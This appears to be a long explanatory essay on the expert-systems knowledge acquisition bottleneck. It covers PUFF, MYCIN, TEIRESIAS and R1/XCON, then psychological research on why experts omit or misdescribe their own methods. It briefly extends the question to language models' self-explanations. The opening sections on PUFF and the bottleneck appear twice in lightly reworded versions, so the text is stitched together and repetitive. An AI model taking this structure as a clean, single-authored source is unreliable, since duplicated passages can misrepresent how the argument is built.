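# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck: getting experts, and language models, to say how they do what they do

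## What was the knowledge acquisition bottleneck?

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the difficulty of getting what a specialist knows into a form that a computer program can use. The phrase comes from artificial intelligence researchers who began building expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s. An expert system is a program that solves specialist problems, such as diagnosing an infection or working out the structure of a molecule, by applying explicit knowledge from human experts. Its builders could often reuse the reasoning part of the program for a new subject, but they had to collect new knowledge each time. This was slow, partly because experts often could not state the rules behind their own decisions.

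### PUFF, a system for reading lung tests

PUFF was a small expert system that interpreted lung-function tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and his group at Stanford University built it with the hospital's physicians, and Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described an early version. In one of the tests, a patient breathes in and out through a tube connected to an instrument that measures flows and volumes. A physician then uses these measurements, and facts such as the patient's age and smoking history, to decide whether the lungs are normal and, if not, what kind of disease is present and how severe it is. PUFF was designed to reach the same diagnosis and print it in ordinary medical English.

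Everything in the program that was specific to lungs sat in 55 rules, each an if-then statement. Rule 31 has four conditions:

- The patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways.
- Gas passes from the lungs into the blood less well than it should, again at least mildly.
- Total lung capacity is 110 per cent or more of the predicted value.
- The air left in the lungs after a full breath out takes up a larger share of that capacity than predicted, by at least 10 percentage points.

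If all four conditions hold, there is strong evidence (0.9) that the obstruction is emphysema. Roughly, over-inflated lungs that trap air and transfer gas badly point to emphysema. The 0.9 is a certainty factor, a measure of the expert's confidence in the rule.

One of Feigenbaum's sample patients had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 48 years and had been referred with a diagnosis of bronchitis. The patient's lung capacity was 127 per cent of the predicted value, and the share of trapped air was 21 points too high. Obstruction was moderately severe and gas transfer was poor, so Rule 31 applied. The printed report includes the rule's finding, and the overall diagnosis was mixed obstructive disease, part bronchitis and part emphysema.

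Two of the four conditions in Rule 31 are not measurements. The severity of the obstruction, for example, is a conclusion that other rules have to supply. *PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) includes one of these rules. It finds evidence of moderate obstruction, with a certainty factor of 0.5, if either of two conditions is met. One is that the flow in the middle of the breath out is between 35 and 45 per cent of the predicted value while the total volume breathed out is above 80 per cent. The part of the program that links rules in this way is the inference engine, and the store of rules and facts it works on is the knowledge base. PUFF's engine worked backwards from the question to be answered. It looked up the rules whose conclusions would settle that question and treated every unsettled condition in those rules as a new question, until it reached the measurements. Along the way,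 it combined the certainty factors by a method that Feigenbaum described as ad hoc but simple.

PUFF's builders took this engine from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford system for infectious diseases, and replaced MYCIN's rules about infections with rules about lungs.

According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook of the time recorded those; they were the "partly-public, partly-private" knowledge of one physiologist at the hospital. The people who worked with him were knowledge engineers, who question an expert and turn the answers into a program's rules. They used 100 cases, chosen to cover the range of diseases. As each piece of knowledge emerged, they wrote it as a rule, added it to the program and ran more cases, so that the expert could see what followed from what he had told them. The results sometimes surprised him and sometimes frustrated him, because there were gaps, inconsistencies, and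 wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far. They repeated this until most of the problems had gone. The whole process took less than 50 hours of the expert's time.

The engineers then ran PUFF on 150 cases they had not used to develop it. Its diagnoses matched the expert's roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a match required the same degree of severity or allowed a difference of one degree.

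A later test added a second physician, from another hospital. Before this test, the engineers revised the rules against 107 cases until PUFF's expert was satisfied, then froze them. Aikins and colleagues report that on 144 new cases, allowing a difference of one degree of severity, PUFF's diagnoses matched its expert's 96 per cent of the time and the outside physician's 89 per cent. The two physicians agreed with each other 92 per cent of the time. PUFF may therefore have been slightly closer to its expert than another specialist was, which would mean that the engineers had captured one man's way of reading the tests as well as the general skill. But the gap is small, and PUFF's agreement with its expert varied from 91 to 99 per cent between diagnostic categories, so I would not rely on these figures alone.

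## What was the knowledge acquisition bottleneck?

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the difficulty of getting what a specialist knows into a form that a computer program can use. The phrase comes from artificial intelligence researchers who began building expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s. An expert system is a program that solves specialist problems, such as diagnosing an infection or working out the structure of a molecule, by applying a store of explicit knowledge from human experts. Its builders could often reuse the reasoning part of the program for a new subject, but they had to build a new store of knowledge each time. This was slow, partly because people who were very good at a job often could not state the rules behind their own decisions.

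### PUFF, a system for reading lung tests

PUFF was a small expert system that interpreted lung-function tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and his group at Stanford University built it with physicians at the hospital, and *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes an early version. In one of the tests, a patient breathes in and out through a tube connected to an instrument that measures flows and volumes. A physician then uses these measurements, along with facts such as the patient's age and smoking history, to decide whether the lungs are normal and, if not, what kind of disease is present and how severe it is. PUFF was designed to reach the same diagnosis and print it in ordinary medical English.

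Everything in the program that was specific to lungs sat in 55 rules, each an if-then statement. Rule 31 has four conditions:

- The patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways.
- Gas passes from the lungs into the blood less well than it should, again at least mildly.
- Total lung capacity is 110 per cent or more of the predicted value.
- The air left in the lungs after a full breath out takes up a larger share of that capacity than predicted, by at least 10 percentage points.

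If all four conditions hold, there is strong evidence (0.9) that the obstruction is emphysema. Roughly, the rule means that over-inflated lungs that trap air and transfer gas badly point to emphysema. The 0.9 is a certainty factor, which expresses how confident the expert is in the rule.

One of Feigenbaum's sample patients had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 48 years and was referred with a diagnosis of bronchitis. The patient's lung capacity was 127 per cent of the predicted value, the share of trapped air was 21 points too high, obstruction was moderately severe and gas transfer was poor, so Rule 31 applied. The printed report included the rule's finding and gave an overall diagnosis of mixed obstructive disease, part bronchitis and part emphysema.

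Two of the four conditions in Rule 31 are not measurements. The severity of the obstruction is a conclusion that other rules have to supply. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) print one of these rules in *PUFF*. It covers two situations. In one, the flow in the middle of the breath out is between 35 and 45 per cent of the predicted value and the total volume breathed out is above 80 per cent. The rule counts this as evidence of moderate obstruction, with a strength of 0.5.

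The inference engine is the part of the program that links rules in this way, and the knowledge base is the store of rules and facts it works on. PUFF's engine worked backwards from the question to be answered. It looked up the rules whose conclusions would answer that question, then treated each unsettled condition in those rules as a new question, until it reached the measurements. The builders took the engine from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford system for infectious diseases, and replaced the rules about infections with rules about lungs.

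They had to get those from a person. According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook of the time recorded them; they were the partly public, partly private knowledge of one physiologist at the hospital. Knowledge engineers, who question an expert and turn the answers into a program's rules, worked with him on 100 cases chosen to cover the range of diseases. As each piece of knowledge emerged, they wrote it as a rule, added it to the program and ran more cases, so that the expert could see what followed from what he had told them. The results sometimes surprised him and sometimes frustrated him, because there were gaps, inconsistencies, and wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far. They repeated this until most of the problems had gone, which took less than 50 hours of the expert's time.

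The engineers then ran PUFF on 150 cases they had not used to develop it. Its agreement with the expert ranged from roughly 90 to 100 per cent, depending on the disease and on whether the severity had to match exactly or could differ by one degree.

A later test added a second physician, from another medical center. This time the engineers had revised the rules against 107 cases until the expert was satisfied, and had then frozen them. Aikins and colleagues report that on 144 new cases, with one degree of severity allowed either way, PUFF agreed with its own expert 96 per cent of the time and with the second physician 89 per cent. The two physicians agreed with each other 92 per cent of the time. PUFF may therefore have matched its expert slightly better than another specialist did, which would mean that the engineers had captured his personal way of reading the tests as well as the general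 skill. The figures alone don't establish this, because the gap is small and PUFF's agreement with its expert varied from 91 to 99 per cent between diagnostic categories. But *Pulmonary diagnostic system*, a 1989 patent with PUFF's expert among the inventors, gives the idea some support, reporting that experience with a later version of the program had shown a need to fit such systems to the habits of individual physicians.

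Both tests compared the diagnoses only with physicians' opinions, which is a weakness if we want to know how good PUFF was at medicine. But agreement with the expert is the right measure of whether the engineers had extracted his knowledge, and that agreement was high. The hospital also used the program, which by 1983 had interpreted more than 4,000 cases. Physicians accepted about 85 per cent of its reports unchanged.

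Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Knowledge Engineering*, define knowledge acquisition as the transfer and transformation of problem-solving expertise from some source into a program. The source can be a person, a textbook, a database or the engineer's own experience. Knowledge elicitation is the part of acquisition done directly with an expert. PUFF's knowledge came mostly from elicitation, although the cases prompted much of what the expert said.

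### Why knowledge was the scarce ingredient

Feigenbaum's argument begins with the claim that a program's performance depends far more on its specialist knowledge than on its method of reasoning. He thought a program could get by with simple inference if it had enough of the right knowledge, whereas many early researchers had looked for powerful general methods. Feigenbaum pointed out that human expertise is specialized too, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

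His main evidence was DENDRAL, a program his group began in 1965 to work out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. It rivalled human experts at reading instrument data only for the few families of molecules about which chemists had supplied specialist knowledge. In one problem, the program's knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the group added a simple theory for interpreting a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, only the correct structure remained. The second theory came with new data, so the added knowledge was not the only reason for the improvement. PUFF also supports the argument, because an engine built for infectious disease worked well on lung disease once it had different rules. All these systems came from Feigenbaum's own laboratory, and he chose them because he knew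 them best. Still, they are decent evidence that the engine was not what held builders back.

Feigenbaum held that most of an expert's knowledge is rules of thumb and good guesses from experience, and that much of it is in no textbook. If performance depends on specialist knowledge, and nobody has written much of it down, then how fast engineers can extract it from people limits what they can build.

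The word "bottleneck" predates this argument and at first referred to a more ordinary problem. Buchanan and Shortliffe trace it to early work on DENDRAL and a 1970 paper. In the first version of that program, carbon's atomic weight of 12 was written into the code, and somebody had to edit the code whenever the program met an element it had no entry for. Moving such facts into tables made them trivial to add. By 1977 Feigenbaum was calling knowledge acquisition "the bottleneck problem" in building applied systems, and he gave it as one reason for META-DENDRAL, which derived rules from recorded data. In a 1980 paper he called it the "critical bottleneck problem". *Experience Using EMYCIN* (Bennett and Engelmore, 1981) opens with the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" as if readers already knew the term.

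Better data structures had not removed the bottleneck because much of the difficulty lay in the conversation between the engineer and the expert. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought the hardest stage was the first, when the engineer helps the expert find a structure for the subject. The engineer knows far less about the field than the expert, and the vocabulary experts use with novices is probably too limited for expert-level problem solving.

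### Unable to say, or only unable to say unaided?

In 1977, Feigenbaum wrote that an expert's knowledge is private because he is unable, and not merely unwilling, to say how he performs: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." People who cite Feigenbaum often forget his second claim, made a few lines later, that this knowledge can be uncovered. A second party, or sometimes the expert himself, can do it by painstaking analysis, provided that they work through a large number of highly specific problems.

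He supported the first claim with little more than a rhetorical question, asking why else doctors and scientists would train by something like apprenticeship. But a trainee may need years of practice at a skill even where a book describes it completely. The history of PUFF gives the claim slightly more support. Aikins and colleagues write that physiologists at the hospital had been toying with the idea of an interpretation program for several years and had found it hard to produce a straightforward algorithm. The physiologists made quick progress once they could write separate if-then rules. But this suggests that at least some of their trouble was with the format, since a person who can't lay out a whole procedure from start to finish may still be able to say what a given set of numbers means.

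PUFF is much better evidence for the second claim. In under 50 hours, working from 100 cases, an expert and a few engineers produced rules that no textbook contained and that matched his answers on cases he had not used to make them. Aikins and colleagues say they chose the problem partly because it was small and self-contained: the measurements came from one laboratory and were already in a computer, and physicians tended to phrase their interpretations in similar ways. These conditions were favourable, so 50 hours is not a reliable estimate of the time it normally takes to capture an expert's knowledge.

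It is also unclear exactly what the engineers had uncovered. Smith and Clayton, in *Another Look at Frames*, report that physicians criticised the interactive version of PUFF for asking questions that did not follow a logical line of reasoning. (The version in daily use read its data from a file.) Aikins and colleagues add that a physician can see a case as a variation on a typical pattern, whereas PUFF had no representation of typical patterns. So the rules reached the expert's conclusions, but apparently not by reasoning as a physician would. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of acquisition methods, describes knowledge acquisition as creating a model of the expert's knowledge and reasoning. On that view, some of the 55 rules may not have been in the physiologist's head before the engineers arrived. The review also complains that builders tended to overvalue experts' own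 claims about how they solve problems.

Know-how is whatever enables someone or something to perform a task well, whether or not anyone can state it. Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is know-how that its holder uses but does not or cannot put into words. A verbal report is anything a performer says about how it did or does a task. The report is faithful if it matches the process that produced the performance. Suppose a physician says he diagnosed emphysema because of the trapped air. This may be sound medicine, and a rule based on it may work well in a program, but the report is faithful only if the trapped air led him to the diagnosis, rather than, say, a resemblance to a patient he saw last week.

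Feigenbaum's question about the physiologist also applies to a language model: whether it can say how it performs and, if not, whether somebody else could find out by working through enough specific problems. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, computing from the text so far which piece is likely to come next. Its know-how is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted by training on a vast number of examples. No knowledge engineer wrote them as rules, and nobody can read them as one reads Rule 31. MYCIN could answer "why?" by displaying the rule it was using, so its explanation matched its working by design. A language model that explains its method is producing more text from the same weights, and because it has learned from a great many human explanations, it can give the usual human account of a task whether or not it does the task that way.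 Many models also write out a chain of thought, the text produced while working on a problem and before the answer, which may or may not match the process that produces the answer.

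## What happened when knowledge engineers asked experts for rules?

Most expert-system projects of the period worked in much the same way as PUFF's engineers, who interviewed the expert, drafted rules, tried them on test cases, and went back to the expert. In *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, Hayes-Roth set out a fourteen-step version that many American projects followed in the early 1980s. Half of the steps are about choosing a problem. Engineers were to look for work that an expert could do over the telephone in between three minutes and three hours, and to avoid areas where experts disagreed about whether an answer was correct. The telephone test excludes most skills that depend on sight or manual dexterity, so projects that followed these steps began with expertise that people could at least talk about.

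Some teams went through several rounds on paper before they wrote any code. *Starting a Knowledge Engineering Project* (Freiling, Alexander and colleagues, 1985) describes how a team at the electronics company Tektronix taped several hours of engineers and technicians explaining how they would find faults in a function generator, an instrument that produces test signals. The team turned the tapes into a "paper knowledge base" of English sentences, with an explanation beside every rule, for the experts to review. A team at Xerox did something similar for Pride, a system that helped engineers design the paper path inside a copier. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), a review of several projects, the team's document ran to more than 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendixes. The experts corrected it, and then the knowledge engineers tried to solve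 new design problems by following it to the letter, which exposed some of the knowledge the experts had been applying without mentioning.

### Correcting MYCIN with TEIRESIAS

MYCIN, the Stanford system that supplied PUFF's engine, asked a physician about a patient with an infection, worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. Randall Davis wrote a second program, TEIRESIAS, so that an expert could find and repair faults in MYCIN's rules without going through a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session with TEIRESIAS.

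MYCIN has just named two likely bacteria, *Escherichia coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejects the list. *Pseudomonas* should not be on it, he replies, and two other organisms are missing. He chooses to let TEIRESIAS guide the search for the fault, and it starts with the organism that should not have appeared. The rule responsible is Rule 184, which has four conditions:

- The category of the organism, meaning the family it belongs to, is not known.
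- The organism is gram-negative, a result of a standard laboratory stain.
- It is rod-shaped.
- It can grow with or without oxygen.

If all four hold, there is weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*.

The expert confirms that the rule is correct but says its first condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have been able to place the organism in the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS therefore goes one link back along the chain and displays two rules that could have established the family. One is for meningitis in infants of about two months or younger. The other, Rule 50, fits this organism's shape, stain and use of oxygen, but it failed because it also requires the patient to have caught the infection in hospital. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied here. A rule must therefore be missing, so TEIRESIAS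 prompts him for one that would let MYCIN conclude that this organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

He types that if the infection is primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere in the body) and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of strength 0.8 for that family. TEIRESIAS interprets English mostly by matching keywords, and it turns his two conditions into four, one of which is again about hospitals. He corrects this with a few commands. When MYCIN runs the case again with the new rule, Rule 383, it can establish the family. The first condition of Rule 184 then fails, so that rule no longer leads MYCIN to *Pseudomonas*.

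Davis points out that the expert's task is narrow by this stage. He has to supply one rule, with a known conclusion, that applies to the current patient, rather than discuss bacteraemia in general. Davis thought this could bring out rules that an expert had never stated or even recognised as rules. That fits Feigenbaum's claim that private knowledge comes out when people work through specific problems. But the session is weak evidence for the claim, because Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule from MYCIN, so the expert was restoring a rule that someone had already managed to write down. The method also assumes that the inference engine is sound and that the expert can think in if-then rules, so that only the content of the knowledge base needs fixing.

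### How the finished systems performed

MYCIN eventually had about 450 rules, and they produced good treatment choices. In an evaluation that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight outside specialists rated treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who or what had chosen them. They judged MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five specialists on the Stanford faculty. Ten cases of one disease is a small test, and the low scores suggest that the judges had strong and differing opinions. Still, this is a better kind of evidence than PUFF's agreement with its own expert, because the judges had no part in writing the rules.

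R1 is the best-documented case of what happened to a set of rules in daily use. John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University began building it in 1978 with the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. The program took a customer's order for a VAX-11 computer, added or substituted parts to make the order complete and consistent, and drew diagrams showing how the 90 or so components fitted together (McDermott, 1981, *R1*). Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed, at least partly because their builders used conventional programming, which made it hard to add knowledge as they learned more.

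The prototype that Digital tested in early 1980 had roughly 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. By the middle of the decade the system, by then called XCON, had about 3,500 rules, had taken more than 50 person-years of work, and configured over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders. According to Hayes-Roth, Digital estimated that the system saved it $10 million a year. Yet the company almost cancelled the project three times. Bobrow and colleagues blame the term "expert system", which led people at Digital to expect an instant expert, while the prototype kept making mistakes, as any new employee would.

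They also classify about 2,500 of the rules that Digital added after the prototype, citing *R1 Revisited* (Bachant and McDermott, 1984) for the system's later history. Somewhat less than 40 per cent of these rules made major refinements to the knowledge, and another 10 per cent made minor refinements to the output. About 35 per cent handled new types of computer, and about 15 per cent extended the task to jobs such as laying out cables. At most about half of the growth, then, could have come from what the first round of elicitation missed or got wrong, and probably less, because some refinements must have corrected the engineers' own errors. The other half came from changes in what Digital sold and what it wanted the program to do, so even perfect interviews in 1979 would not have removed that work.

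### Four ways the rules fell short

Sometimes the expert could not answer. When the Pride team studied a group of engineers at Xerox, it found some who produced plausible designs but could not analyse them to tell whether they met the requirements. Others knew the standard approaches but could not argue for one design decision over another. The team responded by keeping two consulting experts throughout, one in design and one in analysis. Some of these engineers may have lacked the knowledge altogether, rather than having tacit knowledge that a better question would have brought out. A designer can learn that a particular layout works without learning why, and then no technique will extract a reason from him.

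Other experts readily gave an official version of how they worked. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, d'Agapeyeff gives an example from a financial institution that was building a program on the law of small estates. The law reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, and a conventional program would have applied that limit exactly. But an expert would treat an estate of £5,200 much like one under the limit, because the bank already had safeguards for the smaller estates. An engineer who copied the legal rule would therefore have misdescribed how the expert decided. D'Agapeyeff thought that general practitioners had a similar reason to tidy up their accounts. With a full waiting room, they seemed to jump to a diagnosis and then check that it fitted. He suspected that most experts worked this way and were at first reluctant to admit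 it because it went against theory. He reports no comparison of what the doctors said with what they did, so this is an experienced observer's impression.

An answer can also be honest and sound yet useless to the program. Gruber (1989), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Strategic Knowledge*, describes this as representation mismatch, the difference between the form in which people can give knowledge and the form a knowledge system requires. His example is MUM, a program that planned the investigation of patients with chest pain by choosing one test or treatment at a time. When the engineers asked a practising physician how he chose tests, he gave advice such as "do the cheap, quick tests first" and told them to protect the patient against dangerous diseases. Any junior doctor could use this advice, but a program needs the cost and speed of each test, a way to tell when a dangerous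 disease is a serious possibility, and a way to trade one aim against the other when the cheap test is less informative.

The physician could easily describe complete investigations of real patients, but each description was a fixed sequence for one person and failed as soon as a single test result was unavailable. The engineers had to work out the general reasons afterwards by analysing the cases and going back to him. MYCIN's builders had met the same problem with the order of questions and laboratory tests. They got the order they wanted by rearranging the conditions within rules, adding screening conditions and adjusting certainty factors. As a result, nobody could read the strategy off the rules, and the tools for editing and debugging rules did little to help acquire it. Gruber concluded that "transfer" of expertise was a misleading metaphor and that acquisition meant building a model,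 a view also associated with the European KADS project.

Rules that are each correct can still give a wrong answer when combined. In the TEIRESIAS session, the expert approves every rule on the screen, yet the diagnosis is wrong. D'Agapeyeff says that human experts also hold contradictory rules of thumb and may not notice until both apply to the same case, when they make an exception or use another rule to resolve the conflict. At Digital, the staff who maintained R1 sometimes had to redesign a whole set of rules because it interacted with earlier ones. Similar trouble with GARVAN-ES1, a program that interpreted thyroid tests, led its maintainers to ripple-down rules, a method that limits each correction to the kind of case that prompted it.

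Unusual cases caused a related problem. A specialist can reason about one from first principles or by analogy, but MYCIN had no model of how a disease causes symptoms. Hayes-Roth, whose own company sold expert systems, called them "narrow, shallow and brittle" compared with a human expert. A brittle program can fail badly on cases just outside the range its builders prepared it for, often with no sign that it has left that range.

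Good rules could also become useless when circumstances changed. Xerox researchers spent three months on DARN, a prototype for diagnosing faults in a computer disk unit that was taking up 30 to 50 per cent of a repair group's resources. Work then stopped for three months for outside reasons. By the time it resumed, the company had replaced the unit with one whose electronics were on a single board, which technicians could simply swap. Nobody needed the rules about the old unit any more, even if they were all correct.

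### Was elicitation really so hard?

By the late 1980s, some people thought that the field had exaggerated the difficulty. Cullen and Bryman (1988) surveyed expert-system projects and questioned whether knowledge acquisition was the bottleneck it was widely believed to be. d'Agapeyeff, whose company Expertech sold tools for building expert systems on personal computers, had built some 2,000 knowledge bases with his customers. He called it "something of a mystery" how experts had got a reputation for being inarticulate, argumentative and quickly bored. In his view, a confident expert with adequate prompting would exhaust any knowledge engineer. In one early experiment, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions, and found that they could agree on draft rules, though these were far from complete. OKO, a Finnish bank, had an application of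 about 3,000 rules to support decisions on loans to farmers.

There are reasons to discount this. d'Agapeyeff describes the evidence for his applications' success as mainly anecdotal, and he was selling software. Many of the applications interpreted regulations on subjects such as pensions, dismissal and financial compliance, where much of the necessary knowledge was already in print. He also advised planners to change a project's scope if the know-how proved too intangible to program, which was sensible but removed hard cases from the sample. He conceded that what his team had elicited was inferior, in quality and quantity, to what one expert knew. Others who studied business systems were less optimistic. In *Pragmatic considerations for effective knowledge acquisition*, Poulymenakou, Cornford and Whitley (1990) argued that existing techniques were too restrictive for many real business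 problems, particularly managerial ones.

Still, his account of what works is persuasive, partly because people with no stake in his software recommended much the same thing. He had little faith in interviews that gave the expert no prompts and no feedback. His engineers would get a rough program running as soon as they could and use its errors as prompts. When a new combination of data produced a wrong answer, the expert would object with a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of. Without such prompts, important things could stay hidden for a long time. In one project, the engineer first heard of "blue widgets" in a chance remark late in the work. Presumably the expert could have mentioned them at any point, but nobody had asked a question that required it.

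Later reviewers of the field blamed much of the bottleneck on unstructured interviews, in which an engineer with no fixed plan asks an expert to talk about the job. The Tektronix team had seen beginners get stuck at this stage, and advised them to start with one simple, representative problem. Bobrow and colleagues recommended watching experts solve test cases, because asking them to describe their methods would not reveal the real process. The optimists and the pessimists largely agreed that a general request for rules works badly and that specific cases work better. They disagreed about how much know-how stays hidden after good prompting, and none of these accounts includes a measurement of it.

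Hayes-Roth estimated that knowledge engineers' productivity, measured in hours per rule, had doubled roughly every two years for 15 years, as tools improved and engineers gained experience with them. The estimate was rough and treated all systems as collections of rules, and rules per hour doesn't measure whether experts actually use those rules. Still, it is evidence against the idea that experts' difficulty in explaining what they do set a fixed limit on progress. His figures for 1984 also suggest a shortage of knowledge engineers, with about 40 senior ones in the United States for some 70 prototypes under development.

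### How much of the decline can elicitation explain?

Brian Gaines and John Boose started a series of workshops on knowledge acquisition in 1986, at the height of the commercial boom. They planned for about 40 specialists but received some 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend. A market forecast from the previous year projected that expert-system sales would rise about elevenfold between 1985 and 1990. After 30 workshops, Gaines (2000) found in *Knowledge Science and Technology* that the forecast industry had not appeared. Most of the companies on a well-known list of expert-system products no longer existed, and many of the survivors had moved into electronic commerce.

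Elicitation deserves a fair share of the blame. Gaines, who had spent 15 years at the centre of the effort to transfer expertise to computers, thought that it had worked in some domains, but that the large-scale transfer which had excited industry in the 1980s had not happened. He also came to doubt the idea behind the effort, that expertise is a kind of substance which a person possesses and can hand over.

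But a system with good knowledge could still fail to find users. MYCIN did as well as the Stanford specialists in its evaluation, yet hospitals never adopted it for routine care. Knowledge was also not always the largest part of the work. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of the tilt of rock layers around a borehole. The first version was so slow that the company had to rebuild it. The user interface took up 42 per cent of the later version's memory, compared with about 30 per cent for the knowledge base and inference engine together. Schlumberger also learned late in the project that its expert worked in a very different style from a number of others in the field. That was a failure of acquisition, but it would have occurred even if he had described his own methods perfectly.

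Upkeep was also expensive, and Bobrow and colleagues describe projects that ended abruptly when someone finally added up the costs. High expectations made this worse. In a 1984 conference discussion, printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale University spoke of a "deep unease" among established researchers in the middle of the boom. A company promised an expert was likely to give up on a program that needed years of correction, even where, as at Digital, the corrections eventually paid for themselves.

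Part of the decline was also a change of name. Ordinary business software absorbed the technology, and companies began to write "business rules" into their database systems without calling the result an expert system. The web took research effort away from artificial intelligence and gave people another way to consult a specialist, by finding one online. Some expert systems stayed in use. At a fermentation plant run by the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert called Phil, who retired in 1993, spent 40 hours a month looking for problems in the fermentors' data. Engineers there built a program, which the staff called "Phil in a box", that within a few weeks was reliably reaching the same conclusions he would have. It took over that part of his job and paged him or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or could not classify what it found.

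## Why do experts leave out or misdescribe what they do?

Psychologists have three main explanations for the gaps and errors in experts' accounts of their work. The first is that practice turns steps an expert once knew in words into automatic routines. The second is that some skills were never in words. The third is that people who are asked about their own thinking work out a plausible reason instead of remembering what happened. Shadbolt, in *Eliciting Expertise*, a practical guide for knowledge engineers, reports that interviewers run into all three. Some experts attribute a complex decision to a hunch, or say it was obviously the right thing to do. Others work by recognising patterns that they may never have described to anyone. Experts also commonly make a valid decision and then give a false account of how they reached it.

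All three explanations could be true of the same person. A physician might have forgotten the steps of one diagnosis, never have had words for how a very sick patient looks, and give a textbook reason in both cases. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If experts forget the steps through practice, trainees should be able to describe more steps than experts, and experts should describe more when an odd case forces them to slow down. If the skill was never verbal, nobody should be able to state it at any stage, however good the questions are. If experts are constructing plausible reasons, an outsider with the same general beliefs should come up with the same ones.

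### Steps that have become automatic

The best-known version of this idea is knowledge compilation, which the psychologist John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University set out in the early 1980s. In his theory, a learner starts with facts and instructions they can recite, and applies them one at a time. Practice builds each fact into a specific rule for action, so the learner no longer has to recall it, and merges rules that regularly follow one another into a single rule.

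A trainee reading lung tests might remind himself that trapped air suggests emphysema, look up the figure, compare it with the predicted value and then turn to gas transfer. After several thousand tests, he could use a single rule to go straight from the pattern of figures to the diagnosis. The intermediate results would no longer come to mind, so he could not report them, even if he still remembered the sentences from his textbook. This change is called compilation, a term from computing, where a compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that run faster but are much harder to read.

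Richard Clark, David Feldon and their colleagues used this theory to explain why experts leave out so much when they teach. In one study, Sullivan, Yates, Clark and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared each lesson with a full list of steps they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. The three surgeons left out about half of the actions and about 70 per cent of the decisions. When the researchers interviewed the same surgeons, those who had described fewer than half of the steps unprompted described about two thirds when prompted.

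So the surgeons could still describe some of what they had left out. That fits compilation, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that busy teachers skip whatever they assume the student knows. Comparing the surgeons with their own trainees would be a better test, because only compilation predicts that the trainees should be able to describe more. Because the list came from interviews, it can't include a step that no surgeon was able to mention, so the true share of omissions may be higher.

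Experts often describe a step but leave out the reason for it. *Modeling Expertise*, a review of research on training, gives an example from Schoenfeld, who taught mathematics by solving problems aloud in front of his students. He was looking for a relationship between the roots of two polynomials that have the same coefficients in reverse order. His strategy of trying simpler equations and looking for a pattern was easy to follow. But he dropped one pair of roots, saying he saw nothing in it that would generalise, and a student listening to him would not have learned how he could tell. He may once have known a rule for this and compiled it, but it is at least as likely that he never had a rule and had seen a great many equations.

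### Skill that was never in words

Implicit learning means learning to use the structure of something without being able to describe that structure. Arthur Reber began one of the main lines of research on it in 1967. His participants memorised strings of letters that looked random but followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letter could come after which. He then told them that there were rules, without saying what they were, and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. In experiments of this kind, people typically sort 60 to 70 per cent of the strings correctly, when guessing would give 50, yet they can state few of the rules.

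Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used a task closer to a real job. Participants ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ, and tried to keep output at a target level. With workers counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, the program calculated

new output = 2 × workers − previous output,

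and kept the result between 1 and 12. On about two thirds of the turns it also moved the output up or down by one unit at random. This makes the factory confusing to run, because the same decision can have opposite effects. With 600 workers, a factory that has just produced 3,000 tons goes up to 9,000, while one that has just produced 9,000 drops to 3,000.

Across three experiments, practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. The people who controlled the factory best were significantly worse than others at answering the questions. Broadbent and his colleagues came to think people learn in two ways. One is selective, takes effort and produces knowledge that people can report, while the other passively accumulates information about which events go together.

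These results suggest that compilation doesn't fully explain why people can't describe what they do, because the participants had never been able to state the equation and so could not have lost that ability through practice. The results would also be a problem for knowledge engineers if they meant that the best performers were the worst people to ask.

But Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, doubted that experiments like these had shown unconscious learning. They set two conditions for any test of what a person is aware of knowing. The test must measure the knowledge that produced the performance (the information criterion), and it must be able to detect all the person's relevant conscious knowledge (the sensitivity criterion). Reber's participants, for example, may have remembered fragments, such as pairs of letters that often occurred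 together. A new string made of familiar pairs would then look right to them. People who sorted the strings this way would have no rules to report, so a question about rules would not reveal what they consciously knew.

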